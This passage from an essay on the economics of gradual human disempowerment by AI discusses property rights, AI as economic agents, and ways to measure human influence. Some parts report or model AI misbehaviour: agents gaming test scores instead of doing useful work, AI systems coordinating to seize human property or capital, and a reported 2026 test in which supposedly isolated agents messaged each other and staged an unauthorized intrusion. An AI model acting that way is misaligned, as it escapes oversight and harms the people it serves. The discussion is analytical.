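All five could pay the same amount. The kill switches would restore something like the right to strike, although Trammell and Ho warn that badly designed ones would be immensely risky. They also admit that the order isn't strict. A democratic wealth fund that uses its votes aggressively could give people more control than shares scattered among millions of owners, and non-voting shares would give them very little.

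A welfare economist might then ask why the state shouldn't pay people cash and let them buy control if they value it. Trammell and Ho answer that control may also benefit people who don't buy it. Suppose a voting share costs $100 more than a non-voting one, and each voting share held by an ordinary person protects a thousand citizens, including its owner, from domination by the very rich. If that protection is worth $1 to each of them, it is worth $1,000 in total, but the buyer gets only $1 of it, so nobody pays the extra $100. The first welfare theorem assumes there are no such effects on others, so standard economics already contains a reason for markets to supply too little influence.

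Some economists at AI companies now treat influence as a goal in its own right. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess how eleven policies would affect agency and democratic empowerment, separately from their effects on welfare and resilience. They also consider how feasible the policies are and how well they would hold up in different scenarios. The essay appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's essays don't represent Google's official view.

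The separate assessments are useful because a policy can do well on one count and poorly on the other. A Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated method with multiple AI agents to compare 24 measures. It favors a strategy built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes with cash. That could protect living standards well, but on Trammell and Ho's scale it would give people about as little control over capital as a basic income would.

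The other reply to the welfare economist is that influence has value in itself. Imagine two families with identical homes, meals and holidays. One family chose them, while the other received them from an AI that guessed its tastes perfectly. Anyone who thinks the first family is better off can't measure welfare by consumption alone. Perrier builds on the economist Amartya Sen and others who value the range of choices people have as well as the outcomes. In Perrier's model, each person's welfare depends on three things:

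welfare = W(goods, rights over one's own choices, institutions)

Perrier then proves a version of the first welfare theorem for economies with autonomous AI. A competitive market is still efficient if prices or rules account for manipulation, the difficulty of verification, and the gap between what AI delegates pursue and what people want. If all AI systems are only tools, the result reduces to the ordinary theorem.

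These conditions include most of the problems that could separate ownership from control, so the theorem doesn't show that markets would solve them. The theorem also compares outcomes only under the same institutions. A market could be efficient in Perrier's sense under rules that leave people almost no say, and individual purchases might never change those rules.

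## Which assumptions of economic models does the argument reject?

Economists usually change a society's technology in their models, for example by making machines more productive, but keep its institutions and structure as they are today. Kulveit criticized this habit in February 2026 in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. He grants that the mathematics is usually right. But any economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, so most of the hard thinking goes into choosing what to keep.

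He questions the assumption that preferences are stable, since AI might reshape them. The other assumptions he questions that matter most for models of advanced AI are that property stays secure, that only people have goals of their own, and that AI is a capital good.

### Will property stay secure?

Trammell and Patel's forecast that wealth will become ever more concentrated depends heavily on secure property, because a fortune can compound for a century only if courts still recognize it at the end. Patel says explicitly in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that humanity's whole stake in the future relies on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

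Kulveit points out that ownership is often just a row in a database, which matters only while a state is willing and able to enforce it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares making a legal claim against superintelligent AI to waving an index card at the sea.

People could also lose their property legally. One participant in an online debate about property after AGI imagined AI systems that favor high land taxes, and doubted that anyone could then afford to keep a flat with room for several hundred server racks. Suppose a household owns land worth $500,000 and shares worth $1 million, which return 5%, or $50,000 a year. A 2% land tax costs it $10,000 a year. If land becomes 50 times as valuable, the tax rises to $500,000, which the household can still pay if its shares have risen as much. But a 10% tax would take the entire return on the shares, before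 and after the rise. For people who own shares as well as land, the outcome therefore depends mostly on who sets the tax rate.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, argues that AI systems would protect human property if they owned property too. He gives the example of Alaska, whose private and state wealth comes to about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it, but they don't, partly because each would fear being next. In a podcast interview, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he adds the example of Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80%.

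Filan objects that expropriation does such damage when the victims do useful work. If people produced nothing, AI systems could take their property and lose little. Assadi replies that AI systems become obsolete too, so an older system that helps to expropriate unproductive humans sets a precedent for newer systems to expropriate it later. This would deter AI systems only if they expected to become obsolete, couldn't simply upgrade themselves, and believed that expropriating humans could lead to expropriating AI systems. thezvi instead expects AI systems to coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's, as powerful groups have often done to wealthy groups without power.

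The historical evidence doesn't settle this. Alaskans vote, work and could resist, and Russian factory owners ran factories that the country needed. There is no good precedent for owners who can't do any of these things effectively. Secure property is a reasonable assumption for a forecast to 2030, such as the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, but a weak assumption for one covering a century of full automation.

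### Are people the only economic agents?

In growth models such as Korinek and Suh's, all profit eventually pays for human consumption. Kulveit argues that if AI systems had their own goals and the money to pursue them, their spending should count as consumption. Total consumption could then rise while people consumed less.

Under current law, AI systems generally count as tools, products or services, and they can't own or transfer assets, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), an AI system can't set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it, although it might in theory create a limited liability company with no members. Even an AI that broke away from its developer might not keep its earnings. If it sold diagnostic software that depended on the developer's patents, the developer could claim the proceeds.

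AI systems don't need legal ownership to control wealth. In a reply to a critic, Kulveit imagined a philanthropist who sets up a foundation for scientific progress and puts AI systems in charge because people would be less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests all its income. No AI disobeys anyone or owns anything, yet the income never reaches people, and the philanthropist may be unable to undo the arrangement. Competition could favor such organizations. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that firms that pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms that have no effective owners or belong to other firms, because those can reinvest all their profits.

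Kulveit also notes that market models need distinct competitors, whereas AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal answer, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. Its AI managers would need its money and compute to achieve anything, so they would have reason to guard the certificate and avoid paying damages. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize organizations that govern themselves partly by algorithm.

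Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. They answer that without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. A government could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

This is a good reason to prefer A-corps to AI agents that nobody can trace, but it depends on people keeping the political control that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Arbel and colleagues also mention that owners might reward AI managers by letting them spend some of the corporation's assets on their own goals. AI systems would then be consumers in Kulveit's sense, even if humans owned every share.

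Salib and Goldstein (2026) would go further and let AI systems own property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they model humans and AI systems under today's law as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would allow many small trades, so each side would lose future gains by attacking. Assadi describes the proposal as assuming that AI systems would still hire people, for instance to maintain data centers. In Assadi's own version, people could live off land and shares without working, but they would no longer own the AI systems.

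Both plans aim to prevent violence, and both could succeed while people's share of the economy shrank toward zero. According to thezvi, AI systems would find it hard to do business without property rights but would end up with all the capital if they had them.

AI systems are unlikely to gain full property rights in the next few years, since legislators would have to grant those rights. They are much more likely to gain control of property without owning it, because owners can hand over control one decision at a time.

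### Is AI a capital good?

Restrepo treats AI as compute that people own and rent out. Kulveit thinks the division into capital and labor worked because things and people differed in several ways at once. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes almost no decisions and can't learn a new job. Farmers can decide and learn, but their numbers can't grow quickly. AI could multiply quickly, like tractors, and also learn and make decisions, like farmers.

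In a 2025 essay on four ways in which economics training misleads people about AI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes drew a stronger conclusion. By AGI, Byrnes means AI that could, among other things, found a company and run it for years. Byrnes argues that the market for such AI would never settle at a stable price, because it would combine two regularities:

- A larger workforce finds new things to do, so extra workers don't permanently lower the value of labor.
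- Products become cheaper as firms make more of them.

More AI would therefore make AI cheaper to produce without making it less useful, and production would keep growing. Byrnes also complains that GDP can fail to reflect radical change, and that economists study trade but forget that a stronger party may prefer to kill the weaker one and take its property.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that a market can balance supply and demand every day while prices and quantities keep changing, and that economists have long modeled growth this way. Shortages of chips or electricity could also raise costs. This reader thought economists disagree with Byrnes mainly about what AI will be able to do, not about whether to call it capital. Byrnes answered that he was criticizing economists who never consider real AGI, not those who consider it and think it unlikely.

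The growth literature supports the objection. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that investors can build AI workers able to replace people, and their model produces explosive growth from ordinary equations. Treating AI as capital therefore does little to distort forecasts of output or wages.

The argument does more damage to forecasts of who benefits. Byrnes gives slavery as an example. Statisticians would presumably have counted a slave's food as an input, like fuel for a tractor. If the slave became a servant, they would count the same meals as consumption, and GDP would rise although nothing physical had changed. The same question applies to the electricity that an AI system uses. It is an input if the AI works toward what its owners want, and closer to consumption if the AI pursues something else. One reader replied that conventional economics remains the most practical approach until somebody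 shows that AI systems spend independently of their owners. That is a fair demand, and the evidence so far consists mostly of small deviations, such as coding agents that pass a test without solving the problem.

### How strong is the critique?

Kulveit illustrates the danger of hidden assumptions with a calculation. If a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and any wrong one can reverse the result, the forecast holds in only 0.6% of cases (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006).

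The calculation requires the assumptions to be independent. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the forecast can hold in up to 60% of cases. The same calculation also weakens Kulveit's side of the debate. The economic argument for gradual disempowerment has five steps, and if each has a 60% chance of holding, all five would hold in only 8% of cases. People could lose influence in other ways, just as a forecast of rising living standards could come true for reasons its model left out.

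One reader asked which models reach wrong conclusions because they leave out AI consumers, since predictions of explosive growth or a falling labor share seemed unaffected. Kulveit named Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and the essay by Trammell and Patel. His personal guess was that the central assumptions have about a one in 1,000 chance of holding for Acemoglu's estimate and one in 100 for the essay. Acemoglu's estimate is a poor example, because it covers only ten years and depends mainly on how capable and cheap AI becomes, not on who owns property. The essay is a much better example, because it is about ownership. The reader agreed that Trammell and Patel should have stated their assumptions, but thought it would be enough to say in one sentence that alignment succeeds and that law and markets survive. Kulveit answered with the example of the foundation, in which both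 assumptions seem to hold and people still receive nothing.

Kulveit named Anton Korinek as a positive example. But Korinek and Suh also assume that property is secure, owners are human and AI is capital, so Kulveit seems to object less to these assumptions than to economists who don't flag them.

Defenders of standard methods can accept much of this. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht starts from a baseline growth model and asks which assumptions a conclusion needs, and he admits he has no good intuition about the next thousand years. Kulveit accepts such narrow models if their authors mark the limits clearly, but he objects that the limits tend to disappear in summaries and social media posts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) takes the middle position that AI systems can behave much like the agents in economics textbooks, but that machine learning makes their goals hard to know,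 so their behavior may depart from what the theory predicts.

The economist Jakub Growiec largely agreed with Kulveit. He said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups, editors prefer to play safe, and publishing papers on transformative AI is "a nightmare". He finds small changes to established models much easier to publish, but thinks they probably end up irrelevant or misleading. This is one researcher's experience, and other readers pointed to a growing field with its own courses.

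### Models that drop the assumptions

Growiec has tried to replace the division into capital and labor. In *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024), all production needs physical action, from machines or human muscles, and instructions, from human brains or computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but physical action can't replace instructions.

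Suppose each unit of output takes one machine and one person to instruct it. With 100 machines and 80 people, the economy produces 80 units and 20 machines stand idle. Machine owners compete for people to instruct their machines, so nearly all the income goes to the people. If AI can instruct any number of machines, output rises to 100 units. Instructions are no longer scarce, so nearly all the income goes to the machine owners.

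Growiec's summary, *The Hardware-Software Framework*, predicts that economic growth could eventually approach the growth rate of compute while the labor share falls toward zero, unless misaligned AI causes a catastrophe first. Restrepo reaches a similar result while treating AI as ordinary compute, so giving up the old categories changes the explanation more than the forecast.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models AI as having a goal of its own. Firms delegate computing capacity to AI agents that pursue both profit and a score their owners don't value, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the real work. The agents divert some capacity to raise that score.

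When AI agents divert capacity from useful work, each remaining unit earns more, so agents that care partly about profit have less reason to divert even more. In a simplified version of the model, output equals the square root of the product of labor and useful AI capacity. With 100 units of each, output is 100 and a unit of useful AI earns 0.50. If AI agents divert 36 units, output falls to 80 and wages fall by 20%, but each remaining unit of useful AI earns 0.63 because it works with more labor.

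This discipline weakens if diversion endangers the whole economy. Suppose diversion creates a 40% chance of an accident that destroys half of all output. The expected earnings of useful AI then fall back to 0.50, while the agents' score is unaffected. The economy can get stuck with high diversion because the risk makes useful work less attractive. More checking by every firm may not help much, since it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and the values they gave implied little diversion, but that is weak evidence about how AI agents will behave.

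In their dual economy, Growiec and colleagues also drop the assumption that only people own capital. In their last scenario, they no longer assume that property is secure. The two economies compete for energy, land or minerals, and AI systems may seize all physical capital.

| Model | AI has its own goals | AI owns capital | Human property can fail | Prediction for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hardware-Software Framework* | no | no | no | Labor share falls toward zero, owners gain |
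| Pinter | yes | no | no | AI diverts some output, prices partly limit it |
| Growiec and colleagues, dual economy | yes | yes | no | People keep their property, but their share falls toward zero |
| Growiec and colleagues, AI seizes capital | yes | yes | yes | Income is whatever AI allows, possibly nothing |

Economists can drop the assumptions that AI is a tool and that only people own things and still make predictions, which are closer to gradual disempowerment than the standard ones. If they drop the assumption that property is secure, they can't predict human incomes without a model of what AI systems want and what they would gain by leaving people their property. Assadi and Filan debate this, but without a model that could show how strongly AI systems would be deterred from taking that property.

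## What could show that human economic influence is falling?

A falling labor share can't show whether people are losing influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, because ordinary models of automation predict it too. Their argument also predicts that people will make fewer of the economy's decisions and that production will stop following what people want. Researchers could in principle measure both changes, but the data available in 2026 are limited.

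### Two economies with misleading labor shares

Suppose two countries each produce 1,000 a year, of which people consume 600 and firms invest 400. In the first, the owners' economy, machines do most of the work and wages total 100. Every household owns a similar share of the machines. People do their own shopping, vote on what firms build and replace managers who ignore them. In the second, the delegators' economy, wages total 600, but AI assistants choose nearly everything households buy, and AI fund managers decide nearly all investment.

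| | Owners' economy | Delegators' economy |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 10% | 60% |
| Share of output that people consume | 60% | 60% |
| Consumer purchases that a person reviews | 90% | 5% |
| Investments that a person reviews | 80% | 5% |
| All spending that a person reviews | 86% | 5% |
| Extra housing built when households want 100 more | 90 | 20 |

People have six times as much influence in the delegators' economy if we measure it by the labor share, but far less if we measure it by who makes the decisions and how production responds.

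The labor share still matters as a rough indicator of whether people could take the decisions back. Workers in the delegators' economy could stop much of production by striking. People in the owners' economy have more influence today, but they could lose it more easily because they have little such leverage and depend on courts to protect their property.

### How much of output do people consume?

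If production shifts away from what people want, the share of output that people consume should fall. National accounts already report consumer spending, but a fuller measure would also include the government services people consume, such as schools.

Consumer spending can fall as a share of GDP for harmless reasons. People may save more, or a country may be rebuilding after a war. The AI boom could have the same effect. If spending on computers and related equipment grew from less than 2% of US GDP to 10% while all other spending stayed the same, consumer spending would drop from around 70% of GDP to about 64%, even if human investors had approved every data center.

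AI companies' capital spending therefore shows where resources go, but not who directs them. It is also a poor guide to what AI can do. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes a chart, posted by Séb Krier, in which each billion dollars of AI spending brought a gain of 6.58 points on an index of AI progress in 2024 but only 0.76 in the third quarter of 2026.

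The consumption share can also stay high while people lose influence, as in the delegators' economy. Tracking AI investment over time would be more informative. If it kept growing for a decade or more without ever benefiting household consumption, patience would be a less convincing explanation.

### Who reviews purchases and investments?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These would directly measure the transfer of decisions from people to AI systems.

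The available figures measure AI use rather than human influence. The 1.4% of human work that Korinek and colleagues attribute to AI includes writing code and drafting letters, which give an AI no authority to spend money. The Anthropic Economic Index records what people use the AI model Claude for. Even a complete record of delegated tasks wouldn't show whether anyone checked the results before acting on them.

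For purchases, EconoTimes cites a finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that AI-driven traffic to online stores on Shopify rose eightfold in a year. This counts visits, and a person may still have made the purchase. An eightfold rise can also leave AI with a small share, since if it had brought 0.1% of visits, it would now bring 0.8%. Payment companies could provide better data by recording whether an AI started a payment and whether a person approved it.

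Counting decisions would also give too much weight to trivial ones. EconoTimes describes projects that the researcher Ethan Mollick did with Claude Fable 5.2. AI reviewers and fact-checkers found errors and proposed corrections, but Mollick had to judge whether the work as a whole was too long, repetitive or dull. A count of decisions would credit him with a tiny share of the work, although his few judgments largely determined the result.

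Counting human reviews overstates human influence if the reviews change nothing. A firm could test for this by adding deliberately bad purchase orders to the review queue. If its reviewers stop only two out of 100, they have little control over what the firm buys, even though they approve each purchase.

Purchases that an AI makes without human review may still be what people want. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that AI shoppers can compare prices and research products, but that a person's preferences are hard to specify completely, so the AI may buy a worse selection than the person would have chosen. Researchers could ask some households to do their own shopping for a month and compare what they buy with what the AI buys.

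### How much capital does nobody control?

Here, a person controls capital if they can, alone or with others, replace the managers and redirect the money. The share of capital that nobody controls would include AI systems that effectively own themselves and the foundation Kulveit imagines, which AI systems run and nobody can change.

Legal records can't show how much capital AI systems control, because AI systems can't legally own assets and their recorded share is therefore zero. Counting autonomous AI together with foreign owners, as Growiec and colleagues do, wouldn't help either, because foreign owners are people.

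The answer also depends on what counts as control. Suppose a country has capital worth 1,000. Active shareholders control 700, passive shareholders own 250 and could replace the managers but never do, and foundations that nobody can change own the remaining 50. The uncontrolled share is 5% if an unused right counts as control and 30% if it doesn't. Passive shareholders were common long before AI, so the change in the uncontrolled share over time would be more informative than its level.

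### Does production still follow demand?

Economists could test the argument's last step most directly by measuring how much production changes when people want something different. They could study sudden changes in demand, for example after a food scare, and track production over the next year or two. They could test owners' influence similarly, by checking whether shareholders who vote for higher dividends receive them.

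A weak response can have causes other than lost influence. Housing often responds slowly because of planning rules, and a shortage of land or energy could slow other industries. A decline in the response over time that these constraints can't explain would be the warning sign.

National statistics offices publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Economists can use them to estimate how much electricity or how many chips go into the things people consume. This would help detect the machine-only economy Patel describes, which is largely a closed loop because machines don't buy services such as coffee made by a human barista. But the tables count a new data center as investment, whether it will later serve households or only other machines.

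Production could also match demand perfectly because AI assistants steer people toward whatever firms already make. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what people want without an assistant. They could randomly assign households assistants from different companies, or none, and see whether the households' purchases diverge.

### Would wages give an early warning?

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, models how AI changes firms as well as tasks. It distinguishes competence (skill at tasks such as coding) from coordination (how well workers or AI agents work together). In a note on the project, Imas expects AI to affect wages before market structure or employment.

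One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are bad at both tasks but help others work together. Firms then gain access to AI that is only as good as the average person working alone. They can run any number of copies, so output expands and its price falls by about a third. All 14 people keep their jobs, but their wages drop.

| AI's abilities | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators |
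|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| As good as the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Wages can fall long before employment because AI firms compete with human firms on price. When people and AI work in separate firms, the model implies:

wage = cost of an AI copy × output per worker in a human firm ÷ output per copy in an AI firm

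Unemployment could give no warning that human economic influence is falling. Suppose an AI copy costs $10 an hour and nobody will work for less than $15. If workers are three times as productive as AI copies, they earn $30. When AI improves and workers are only twice as productive, they earn $20 and all keep their jobs. Once they are less than 1.5 times as productive, their pay would fall below $15, so the firms staffed by humans close and everyone loses their job at once.

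The order doesn't always hold, even in the model. When people and AI work in the same firm and wages are already as low as people will accept, AI can gradually replace them without pay falling further. In one such case, the number of human specialists drops from 4.58 to zero while their wage stays the same. Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

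Falling wages would be a sign of lost income rather than lost influence. Coordinators' pay relative to specialists' may be a better sign of who makes decisions. It rises from 58% to 123% between the first and last rows of the table, because highly skilled AI still needs people to organize it. When AI also becomes better at coordinating, some or all of the coordinators lose their jobs. If managers' pay rose relative to other professionals' and then fell sharply, AI might be taking over the organizing. Imas and colleagues describe demand for experienced managers as steady or rising in 2026, so this fall in pay doesn't seem to have started.

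Coordination also limits how large firms can grow. In the example:

best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

A firm does best with six workers when coordination is 0.75, about 43 when it is 0.96 and 174 when it is 0.99. When coordination is above 1, a larger firm is always more productive, and a single AI firm could supply an entire large market. Employment can collapse before coordination reaches 1. In one simulation, all twelve specialists have work until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose it.

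Real AI teams are still well below these values. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) reports that their output grows with team size to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40% to 60%. Tracking this exponent would give earlier warning than employment statistics, because it could approach 1 before firms reorganize.

Better coordination among AI agents may not serve the people who deploy them. Imas and colleagues cite a July 2026 security test in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages, then organized an unauthorized intrusion by 700 agents into the AI company Hugging Face. An early-warning system would need to record what teams of agents coordinate on, as well as how much they produce.

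### Proposed indices

Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital. This requires deciding which payments count as AI's. Suppose a firm pays $100 for AI legal advice, of which $60 covers chips and electricity, $15 pays the developer's staff and $25 is the developer's profit. AI's share could be the whole $100, the $85 that isn't wages, or zero, because every dollar goes to a person or a company.

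*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong influence). It counts a loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. But the scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed, so a society that ten people control might score as high as a democracy.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is about individuals who rely on AI advice, but its four requirements for a measure of human power are useful here. The measure should not depend on assumptions about people's goals, should reflect steering rather than luck, should have a meaningful zero and one, and should express a loss as a number. The consumption share fails the second requirement because people can receive a large income that they did nothing to bring about.

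The index in *GAGI* (2026) uses only published data, so economists could calculate it today. It multiplies GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient and adjusts for prices. Because it measures living standards and inequality, it would stay the same if AI took over every investment decision in the owners' economy without changing anyone's income.

An index could also measure how easily people could take decisions back from AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, based partly on studies of outsourcing. At that rate, 43% would remain after ten years. If firms lost their skills as quickly, owners might keep every legal right and still lack people who could run the business. But nobody has shown that the 8% rate applies to firms that delegate to AI.

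These proposals don't yet provide a number for people's influence over any real economy. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, a page on research gaps, lists only two resources on the subject: the disempowerment paper and the Anthropic Economic Index.

### What would change the debate?

Several results would count against the disempowerment argument:

- AI makes most purchases and investments for years, yet production follows human demand as closely as before.
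- Owners can still replace AI managers and collect the profits when they choose to.
- Firms that keep people in charge of major decisions survive in competitive markets.

To show that the disempowerment argument adds something to economics, its supporters would need evidence that delegating decisions to AI matters separately from income and ownership. Suppose many industries have the same labor share and similar owners, but AI makes 10% of the decisions in some and 90% in others. If production responds equally well to demand in all of them, ordinary measures of income and ownership are probably enough. If it responds much less where AI makes most of the decisions, even after accounting for scarce inputs, those measures miss something important. Evidence that AI managers routinely avoid paying dividends that shareholders have voted for would also support the argument.

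A lower labor share, higher unemployment or faster growth would not settle the dispute, because standard models can produce all of them while people keep control. Good results over the next few years would not settle it either, since Duvenaud expects the danger to come later. Supporters of the argument would have to state in advance how much delegation it takes before production should respond less to people, or they could dismiss any favorable result as too early. Trading, product recommendation and logistics would be good places to start testing this, because algorithms already make some of the decisions there.
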